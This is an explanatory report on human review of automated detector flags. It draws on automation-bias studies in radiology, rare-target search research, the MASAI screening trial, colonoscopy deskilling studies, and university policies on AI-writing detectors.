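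People can notice something different about a fake even when they fail to identify it. In Erscoi and Kinnunen's experiment, listeners marked the parts of a recording that sounded artificial, and they detected fully synthetic speech at below-chance levels. Yet they rated real and synthetic speech differently on qualities such as how mechanical a voice sounded. The scoring may partly explain the poor detection, because it checked each fifth of a second separately. A listener who suspected a whole recording but marked only its oddest moments would have got a low score.

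### When the reviewer sees the flag

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast images, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

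| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Experience helped a good deal, but they still gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases where they needed to overrule the AI's suggestion.

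The system's suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 test mammograms, or 70%. If the rates in the table apply to that mix of right and wrong suggestions, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%, which is barely better than the system alone. The first two groups would have done better by accepting every suggestion, because they rejected some of the correct ones.

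These figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, points out that the radiologists were responding to a simulated system, not a product in use. Few hospitals would knowingly keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time. A wrong BI-RADS category also isn't necessarily a wrong diagnosis. The gap between the two columns overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, since right suggestions probably raised the figures in the first column. Isolating that harm requires knowing how the same radiologists judge the same images without any suggestion.

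In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI and once without. The table shows how often they rated a scan as unremarkable when the AI had flagged a harmless feature as an aneurysm.

| Readers | Without AI | With the false flag |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 readings | 7 of 30 |
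| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The inexperienced readers' rate fell by 40 percentage points, from 63% to 23%, as large a drop as in the illustrative review. With 99 false flags, they would clear about 63 without seeing the flag and 23 after seeing it. This estimate counts every rating above "unremarkable" as upholding the flag, which is too strict because a reader might give a slightly higher rating and still decide against an aneurysm. With only three readers at each level, the result for the very experienced readers doesn't prove that experts are immune, and the experts in Dratsch and colleagues' study clearly weren't.

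A reviewer who changes their mind after seeing a flag may be correcting an oversight rather than showing bias. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some trainee radiologists who revised their ratings after seeing an AI's output said it had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. About as many said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. When trainees kept their rating but became more confident, the usual reason was trust in the AI. An institution that treats a reviewer's confident agreement as independent confirmation could therefore be counting the tool's opinion twice.

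### Cases without a flag

Reviewers can correct a tool's misses only if they examine cases it has passed, and people do this badly. One reason is complacency, or monitoring a tool too little because they expect it to work. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance. Forty participants flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed.

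The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than the others did. The difference disappeared when monitoring was the only task. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the later studies and also found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for attention. A clerk who checks passed payments between telephone calls has such competing tasks, unlike someone who does nothing else for an hour.

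Targets are also rare among unflagged cases, which makes them harder to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30% and decided much more quickly that nothing was there.

Professional searchers also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found this in screeners who had just completed their training. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which readers missed 30% of cancers mixed into their ordinary clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

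Very rare targets are even harder to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

The tool in the example leaves 10 targets among 9,811 unflagged cases, or 0.1%. If reviewers found 27% of them, as the players did, they would find about three, examining roughly 3,600 cases for each target found. If they also wrongly saw the target in 1% of the other cases, they would add 98 false findings, almost as many as the tool itself produces. Reading every unflagged case is a poor way to make up for a detector's misses, except where a miss would do extreme harm and someone can check the new findings quickly. This objection doesn't apply to reviewing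 a small sample to estimate how many targets the tool misses, which takes much less work.

Targets are common among flagged cases, at 48%, so reviewers should miss fewer of them, but they may also become too willing to uphold false flags. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses of rare targets. The only one that worked mixed in short bursts of searches where targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms. Reviewers who spend all day on flagged cases might shift in the same way, though this is an inference from searches without a detector. At a base rate of 0.1%, where only 8% of this tool's flags are correct, the cry-wolf effect is the more likely danger.

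### People and tools together

Groh and colleagues asked participants to judge each video, then showed them the model's prediction and let them change their answer. According to *Diverse Misinformation*, people alone were right 66% of the time, the model alone 65%, and people who had seen its prediction 73%. But wrong predictions often made participants less accurate.

If people and the model made errors independently, both would be right about 43% of the videos and both wrong about 12%, and they would disagree on the remaining 45%. A participant who always chose correctly between the two would reach 88% accuracy. Reaching 73% requires choosing correctly in two thirds of the disagreements, which is better than a coin toss but achieves only about a third of the possible improvement from 66% to 88%.

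In experiments that pair people with AI, the two together do not usually outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

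| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 |

On average, AI helped people, but people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The last two rows are the most useful to someone planning a review. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with an earlier experiment that used the same procedure for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better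 at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. This fits the rule from the discussion of confidence scores that knowing a tool's chance of being right helps only people who are sometimes more likely to be right than the tool.

The results varied widely, and the experiments predate most current tools. As detectors improve, more reviewers will probably be in the same position as the people who judged hotel reviews. Showing reviewers explanations or confidence scores may not change this, since neither made a significant difference on average.

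These averages are weaker evidence against reviewing flags than they appear, because most of the experiments asked people to decide every case and scored all errors together. An institution that reviews flags usually wants to avoid false findings and may accept more misses to do so. Total errors can also fall when review does not make upheld flags more reliable. The tool in the example makes 109 errors, of which 99 are false flags and 10 are misses. A reviewer who tossed a coin for each flag would reduce the total to about 105, because slightly more than half of the flags are false, but the flags she upheld would be no more reliable than before. The institution should instead judge whether any gain in the reliability of upheld flags is worth the number of true flags lost.

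### Evidence, time and feedback

A reviewer's errors are most likely to differ from the tool's when she has different evidence. A teacher who rereads a flagged essay sees the same words the detector processed. If she asks the student to explain the argument, she gets evidence the detector didn't have. Suppose the detector has flagged 90 essays correctly and roughly 100 wrongly, and that half of the students who used AI can't explain their essays, along with 10% of those who didn't. If she upholds a flag only when the student can't explain the essay, she upholds 45 true flags and about 10 false ones, so 82% of the flags she upholds are correct. She also dismisses the other 45 true flags.

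Even a student's spoken explanation of her work may be less independent of the detector's flag than it seems. A student working in a second language might write the uniform sentences that set off a weak detector and also struggle to explain herself aloud. The teacher would then see two apparent signs of AI use, both caused by her limited fluency. Her saved drafts would be better evidence in that case, since they don't depend on how fluently she speaks.

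Reviewers also need to be able to see or hear the evidence. In *What I See is What I Hear*, Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested 80 people in person, each with 30 video clips. Hearing participants were right 88.0% of the time, and deaf and hard-of-hearing participants 76.4%, mainly because they more often called authentic clips fake. When only the sound was fake, deaf participants without a cochlear implant recognised 41% of the clips as fake, against 90% for hearing people. When both sound and picture were fake, the groups scored between 84% and 87%. A hearing moderator who works from a transcript or with the sound off also lacks the audio evidence, however careful they are.

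More time helps with some errors. People who miss rare targets often answer too quickly, and in one experiment they caught such mistakes when they could correct their last answer. But the six attempts by Wolfe and colleagues that failed included forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They tested 60 people on searches where targets appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attribute most misses of the rarer targets to wandering attention. People whose minds are wandering can miss a target even when they look at the image for longer.

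Feedback seems to improve accuracy modestly. Players of Müller and Choong's game learned after every recording whether it was fake. They were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds, and those who had played more than 15 rounds were right 71% of the time. Improvement stopped after about 20 rounds. Some of the gain may come from weaker players giving up, as only 136 of the 1,768 were still playing at round 50. In *Warning*, hearing examples of deepfakes before the test, without feedback on answers, raised the AUC only from about 74% to 76%.

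Reviewers at work seldom get such answers, and teachers hardly ever do. If a university judges a teacher's reviews by how often she agrees with the detector, the feedback she gets rewards her for copying the detector's mistakes.

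## Arranging the review and checking that it works

Before anyone opens a case, the institution decides when the reviewer sees the flag, how many people look at each case and how long they have. These choices determine much of the review's quality. Later, the institution has to check whether reviewers are correcting the tool's mistakes or only agreeing with it.

### Judging before seeing the flag

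One way to keep a flag from swaying a reviewer is to have her judge the case first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of making people think before they accept a machine's suggestion. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. People in the ordinary designs saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the "cognitive forcing" designs, they either made their own choice first and could then revise it, clicked a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it.

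| Picking the ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think recovered a little under half of the accuracy they had lost because of wrong suggestions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so participants must have done worse on the meals where the AI was right. Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the time, the averages imply that accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%. A hospital looking for tumours might not accept that trade-off, but a university might, because wrongly upholding a flag harms a student more than dismissing a correct one harms anyone else.

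The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment supports making people pause but doesn't favor having them judge first. Judging first does have a practical advantage over a delay or a button, because it leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before she saw the flag. The institution can then count how often the flag changed her mind, and in which direction.

Reviewers may dislike the extra step. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. An institution that lets its staff choose the review screen they like could therefore end up with the one that misleads them most. Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy mental effort with people who don't. Both groups got better at spotting the ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only those who enjoy mental effort got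 significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best substitute.

Judging first is harder to arrange for flags than for meals, because a teacher whose queue contains only flagged essays already knows the tool's verdict. To hide it, the university has to mix in unflagged essays. For the 189 flagged essays in the earlier example, it could add 189 unflagged ones, shuffle them all, and ask teachers to judge each one before revealing whether it was flagged. This doubles the reading, so a university with many flags might do it for only some of them.

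The review also needs a rule for changing a verdict after seeing the detector's result. A reviewer who clears an essay and then learns that it was flagged may notice something she missed, or she may just defer to the tool. It seems reasonable to let her change her verdict if she writes down a reason based on the essay itself, not just the flag.

### A second reviewer

Breast screening has long relied on two readers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that in Germany and elsewhere, two radiologists usually interpret each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference or arbitration may follow. European guidelines recommend double reading, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries have trouble finding enough radiologists to do it.

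A second reviewer's benefit, like the first's, depends on independent judgment. The better reviewer in the earlier example, who upholds 90% of true flags and clears 80% of false ones, leaves 81 true flags and 20 false ones standing when she works alone. If a second reviewer with the same rates works independently, and a flag stands only when both uphold it, about 73 true flags and four false ones remain. An upheld flag is then right 95% of the time, up from 80%. But if the second reviewer also upholds half of the first one's 20 false flags, ten remain, and the figure is 88%. If she simply adds her signature after seeing the first one's, the figure stays at 80%.

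The second reviewer should not know the first one's verdict. Both reviewers can also finish before they see the tool's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so it could not influence their readings. If the AI's risk score exceeded a preset level, the case went to the consensus conference even when neither radiologist had selected it.

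Requiring both reviewers to agree before upholding a flag suits accusations, where a false finding is worse than a missed one. In the example, two reviewers under this rule dismiss eight more true flags than one reviewer would. Where a miss is worse, as in cancer screening, it is better to discuss any case that either reader selects.

### Sorting cases by score: the MASAI trial

Having two people read every case is expensive, so an institution may want to use the tool's score to decide which cases get a second reader. The largest test of this is MASAI, a Swedish trial of mammography screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence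 model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Lund University explains that the software also marked suspicious findings on the images.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the standard group, a difference just short of statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, summarises a later analysis that found 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, with 44% less reading for the radiologists. If that percentage refers to the number of readings, only about one examination in eight had a second reader.

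Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, in January 2026. They counted interval cancers, which are cancers not found at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
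| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The trial's main purpose was to check that less reading did no harm. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI support if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with standard reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI support met that standard. The trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that the study "was not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2026), meaning that it wasn't designed to be large enough to show a reduction.

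The higher detection rate also needs careful interpretation. AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but the AI group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Apart from chance differences between the groups, most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been noticed before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or some may never have caused trouble. Either way they raise the detection rate, because that rate is the share of known cancers that screening found, and similar cancers in the standard group had not yet been found. The expert panel leans towards a real benefit, since most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Results from later screening rounds would help to settle whether there is one.

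MASAI is strong evidence that a good tool can be used to decide which examinations need a second reader. At least one radiologist looked at every examination, so the trial provides no evidence for leaving low-scoring cases unread. The AI group had both the sorting and the marks on the images, so their effects can't be separated.

Sorting by score gives the tool's own misses the least human attention. *Performance across different versions* compared the software version used in MASAI with a newer one on past examinations. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and the newer one to 93.5%. Both gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, so under MASAI's rule more than half of these would have had a single reader. Because the versions score differently, an update can also change who gets a second reader without anybody deciding that it should. A hospital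 should rerun the comparison on its own past cases before installing an update.

The MASAI trial assigned second readers to the mammograms most likely to show cancer. A university has to guard against a different error, the false flag, so it should assign a second reader to every essay that could lead to a finding against a student, including those with very high scores. A high score makes a false flag less likely, but it also makes a single reviewer less likely to question the flag.

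### Records, time and authority

Whoever runs the review needs a record of the tool's score, version and threshold, and of the reviewer's first verdict, final verdict and reasons. Without this record, nobody can later tell whether the review helped.

But a permanent record may also make reviewers more reluctant to overrule flags. If a radiologist overrules a flag and the patient turns out to have cancer, the file shows that she dismissed a correct warning. If she upholds a false flag, the patient has some further tests and the matter usually ends there. A reviewer who wants to protect herself will therefore uphold doubtful flags. The institution can reduce this pressure by examining wrongly upheld flags as closely as wrongly dismissed ones, and by judging reviewers on many cases rather than on one that went badly.

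What a reviewer can find out depends on how much time she has. If reading a flagged essay takes 20 minutes and talking to the student takes another 30, reviewing 189 flags takes about 158 hours, or four working weeks. If the university allows one week, she has under 13 minutes per flag and will have to skip the conversation, which is the part that gives her evidence the detector didn't have. The university would do better to raise the threshold and review fewer flags properly. It would miss more AI-written essays, but it would know that it was missing them. If it hurried the reviews instead, its reports wouldn't distinguish them from proper ones.

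A reviewer also needs the authority to overturn the tool's result, and doing so has to be as easy as agreeing with it. If she can uphold a flag with one click but has to write a page and get a manager's approval to dismiss it, the procedure favours the tool. The simplest remedy is to ask for equally detailed written reasons in both cases.

### Losing the skill to review

A reviewer who works with a tool every day may gradually get worse at judging cases without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations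 done without AI in the three months before the detector was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the detector arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients on days when they worked without it. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

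With the detector on, the detection rate was 25.3%, about 3 points higher than on days without AI. It was also about 3 points lower than before the tool arrived, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. Someone who compared only the days with and without AI would conclude that the tool had raised detection. An institution should therefore measure how well its staff do unaided before it switches a tool on, because it can't recover that baseline afterwards.

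The study has serious weaknesses, several of which the researchers point out themselves. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on January 1, 2022, mid-study, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so both the patients and the pace of work may have changed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that adjusting for known differences between the patients probably left others uncorrected. The study also lacks data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Among the most worrying growths, the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before and slightly more cancers, though the numbers were small.

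van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title, accept that something changed but dispute what it means. They call it skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to others, such as exposing the whole bowel wall, and this does no harm as long as the institution preserves the abilities people need when the tool is absent or wrong. That is a fair point about a doctor who will always have the tool. It is less reassuring for someone whose job is to review flags, because she is there for the cases where the tool is wrong. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, members of the Polish team described their study as one that generates hypotheses and called for proper trials.

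A prospective trial from Norway has since found no loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had a detector, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

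| Doctors | Before | With the detector | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors made a statistically significant gain while using the tool. Neither group was significantly better or worse after losing the tool than before using it. But the result doesn't rule out a moderate decline, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%.

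Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the detector on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so a loss of skill might last only while doctors keep using the detector. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), makes this explanation less convincing. One hospital put detectors in half of its examination rooms for three years, and detection in the other rooms did not decline in an analysis of 4,712 matched patients. But doctors could have improved through ordinary practice over the three years, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

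On this evidence, loss of skill is a risk worth checking for but not an established effect. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods of routine work or simulation with the tool switched off, and auditing performance with and without it separately. These checks take little effort compared with the harm they might prevent. A teacher who reviews flagged essays, for example, could judge a small batch with known answers every term before seeing any flags. This would give her practice and show whether she was getting worse.

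### Measuring reliance with planted cases

A new design can change what reviewers do without clearly changing how much they say they trust the tool, which many institutions would ask about first. *Designing for Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, 2024), a dissertation that reviews research on the subject, sorts the field's concepts into beliefs, intentions and actions, and a questionnaire can measure at most the first two. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, forcing designs reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 64% to 48%, but average trust in the AI fell only from 3.9 to 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, which could easily have been chance.

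To measure how much reviewers rely on the tool, the institution needs cases whose true answer it knows. It can plant these among the ordinary cases and see what reviewers do. For example, it could plant 100 cases, of which the tool gets 80 right.

| Reviewer | Right reports followed | Wrong reports overturned | Correct decisions | Agreement with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 | 100% |
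| Overrules selectively | 72 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 86 | 78% |
| Overrules at random | 62 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 66 | 78% |

The selective reviewer makes the most correct decisions, even though she agrees with the tool much less often than the first reviewer. The third reviewer has the same agreement rate as the selective one but makes by far the fewest correct decisions. So the institution can't use agreement rates to tell good review from bad. It has to report two figures for each reviewer, the share of the tool's right reports that the reviewer follows and the share of its wrong reports that the reviewer overturns. For the selective reviewer these are 90% and 70%.

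If all 100 reports are flags, the same figures mean that she upholds 90% of true flags and 30% of false ones, so the odds that a flag is right triple when she upholds it. If she reviewed flags from the tool in the earlier example, which are right 48% of the time, the ones she upheld would be right 73% of the time.

The total number of correct decisions is less useful because it depends on how often the tool is wrong in the planted set. If the tool were right in 95 of 100 cases, the selective reviewer would make about 89 correct decisions, and the reviewer who always agrees with the tool would make 95. The selective reviewer would still protect an innocent person better, because she would overturn most of the false flags.

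A hundred cases also give only a rough measure of a single reviewer. She overturned 14 out of 20, so her true rate could be from about 46% to 88%. She was right in 14 of the 22 cases where she overruled the tool, but a reviewer whose overrulings each had a 50% chance of being right would do at least that well about one time in seven. Results for a whole team over a year are much more reliable than a ranking of its members after one month.

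The planted cases must resemble the real ones, especially in their errors. A real detector makes its mistakes on unusual essays, such as very formulaic ones, and these may mislead the reviewer as well. Invented flags on ordinary student essays are easier to dismiss, so a test that used them would overstate the reviewer's accuracy. To collect 20 genuine false flags from a detector with a false positive rate of 1%, a university would have to run it on about 2,000 essays that it knows students wrote. It could use essays from before ChatGPT, or share a collection with other universities. A hospital can use old scans with a confirmed diagnosis, and an airport can send its own staff through with packed suitcases.

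Reviewers should know that some cases are planted, but not which ones, and should see them during ordinary work, because they will take more care than usual in an announced test. The planted cases also shouldn't make targets much more common than usual, since that would make targets easier to find. Someone must keep track of the planted cases so that nobody sends a summons to an invented student or spends time looking for one.

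Planted cases can also give teachers the feedback that their ordinary reviews lack, and this may be worth as much as the measurement. If the university tells teachers the answer to each planted case soon after they judge it, they can learn which kinds of essay the detector gets wrong and which kinds they get wrong themselves.

### Signs that review is failing

Planted cases take time to prepare, and ordinary records can give an earlier warning. The best-known warning sign is an overturn rate near zero, but what counts as too low depends on the tool. The reviewer who upholds 90% of true flags and clears 80% of false ones would overturn about 47% of flags if 48% of them were right, and about 11% if 98% were right. Before the review starts, an institution should use the tool's tested error rates to calculate the overturn rate it expects, since almost any rate can seem reasonable afterwards.

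Other signs to look for in the records are:

- The overturn rate stays the same after the maker updates the tool or the institution changes the threshold, although the share of correct flags must have changed.
- Reviews get shorter as the queue gets longer, or take the same two minutes whatever the case.
- The written reasons repeat the tool's explanation and mention nothing that the reviewer found herself.
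- Reviewers who judge first and then see the flag nearly always change their verdicts towards the tool, including on planted cases where it is wrong.
- Reviewers with randomly assigned cases overturn very different shares of them, so that the result depends on who happens to read the file.
- Reviewers do worse on the batches they judge without the tool than they did before it arrived.
- Appeals succeed often against flags that reviewers have upheld.

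None of these proves that a review is worthless. Short reviews may reflect easy cases, and a team that has just learned from its planted cases may well agree more often with a good tool. A very high overturn rate is also worth checking. If reviewers dismiss nearly every flag, either the tool is poor and the institution is paying people to reject its flags, or the reviewers have stopped reading the cases.

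## Writing rules on what a flag may lead to

Reviewers can protect a wrongly flagged student only if her case reaches them and the university lets them act on what they find. Both depend on the university's written guidance, which has to specify what staff may use the detector for, what evidence they need besides a flag, who decides, what the student is entitled to see, how she can appeal and when the university will stop using the tool. The rule universities and regulators state most often is that a flag must not be the only evidence against a student. This is a good rule, but it does little if nobody enforces it until the student appeals.

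### Washington State University

Washington State University had this rule, but in February 2026 Bill Davis, a vice provost, told instructors that the university had ended its contract for Turnitin's AI detector and would keep the plagiarism software. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026) gives three reasons: false positives, the distress they cause, and students' inability to raise a problem with the detector's report beforehand, because only instructors see it.

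Davis estimated the number of false positives by applying a rate of 1%, the lower end of the range he attributes to Turnitin, to the 148,547 assessments that the detector analysed in autumn 2024. The result, about 1,485 false flags, assumes that students wrote all of the assessments themselves. If AI wrote a fifth of them, the estimate falls to about 1,188. Davis doesn't give the total number of flags, so readers can't work out what share of them could have been false.

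Davis's memo is also the source of the 33% mentioned earlier, the share of the hearing board's AI cases that ended in a finding of "not responsible" because a detector's report was the only evidence. According to Washington State University's *Detecting and Reporting Misconduct Related to Generative AI*, the board hears appeals from students whom an instructor has already found responsible, so the 33% is a share of the cases that reached the board, not of all accusations. These students were not necessarily innocent, since the board only had to find the evidence insufficient. But the figure does mean that some instructors were finding students responsible based on a flag alone, which the university prohibited. The board corrected this only for students who appealed.

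The Washington State University Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* contains a post by some faculty members who objected to the cancellation, and a reply. The objectors pointed out that much of Davis's case concerned a use of the detector that was already forbidden. Some of them had used a flag only as a reason to compare an essay with the student's earlier writing or to look for firmer evidence. They also asked how the university had measured students' distress, and what would replace the detector in online courses with a lot of writing. The reply accepts that instructors generally don't rely on the detector alone, but doesn't explain why the university couldn't have kept it for the permitted use and enforced the rule earlier.

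### The cost of an inquiry

Australian Catholic University (ACU) had also advised its staff, in *Student usage of AI tools*, to use the detector's percentage with caution and to look for other signs of AI use, such as fabricated references. In March 2025 it announced in *Turnitin AI indicator tool* (2025) that it would switch the detector off as a pilot and that staff would no longer see the percentages.

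*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), a later investigation by the Australian broadcaster ABC, cites internal documents recording nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called these figures "substantially overstated". She said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and had immediately dismissed any case in which the detector was the only evidence. Other documents obtained by the ABC indicate that staff regularly relied on the detector's report alone. Both accounts could be partly true if staff disagreed about what counted as other evidence, but the public record isn't enough to tell.

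Dismissing a case doesn't undo the harm of having opened it. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. During that time her transcript was marked "results withheld", which she believes is partly why she missed out on a graduate job. Other students told the ABC that they had to prove their innocence. University staff asked some of them for their internet search histories, a practice that Broadley said had ended.

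White and Curtis (2026) studied this kind of harm in *Students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* and recommend shorter investigations. The evidence is thin. According to the University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct*, only 22 students in the survey had been under investigation, and the researchers compared them with more than 1,000 others. Some of the 22 may have broken the rules, and anxious students may have been more likely to take part. But the finding is plausible, and it fits what a University of Melbourne student told Farrago, the university's student magazine, about waiting months over an allegation that the university later dismissed.

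A university that allows staff to open an inquiry because of a flag should therefore count inquiries into innocent students as a harm, even if every student is cleared. It can reduce that harm by letting a teacher ask a student about her essay without making an allegation, withholding her marks or putting anything on her record. If someone other than the teacher has to check the evidence before the university makes a formal allegation, the rule against using a flag as the only evidence also protects students who would never have appealed.

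### What counts as further evidence

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for students in England and Wales, has dealt with several complaints that began with a flag. In its *Casework note*, it advises universities to weigh a range of evidence and stresses that the burden of proving misconduct is on the university, not the student. Its case summaries, published in July 2025, show that a panel can consider evidence besides the detector's result and still treat a student unfairly.

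A university called an international student to an oral examination after Turnitin flagged their coursework. The examiners decided that the student didn't understand the work well enough and gave it zero. The student said that a long time had passed since they did the coursework. The OIA upheld the complaint, partly because the university had relied on the oral examination alone and hadn't asked how the student went about the assignment. Poor memory of old coursework is weak evidence of AI use, because students also forget work they wrote themselves.

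In another case, a panel recorded that a student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but according to the transcript, the student had described using Google to find synonyms because English was not their first language. The university hadn't looked at notes or drafts, although its own procedures called for them. The OIA criticised the panel for never asking whether the detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers, though it did not find that the detector was biased. The student was only partly successful, because the OIA accepted the university's separate finding that someone else had given them too much help.

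Invented references are better evidence than an awkward interview because anyone can check whether a source exists. According to Gulf News' *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme*, Dubai's highest court upheld a student's dismissal in October 2026 even though he argued that detectors were unreliable. A court-appointed expert had found that his thesis cited judicial rulings that didn't exist. The court reasoned that doubts about the detector did not invalidate this evidence, which did not depend on the detector's result.

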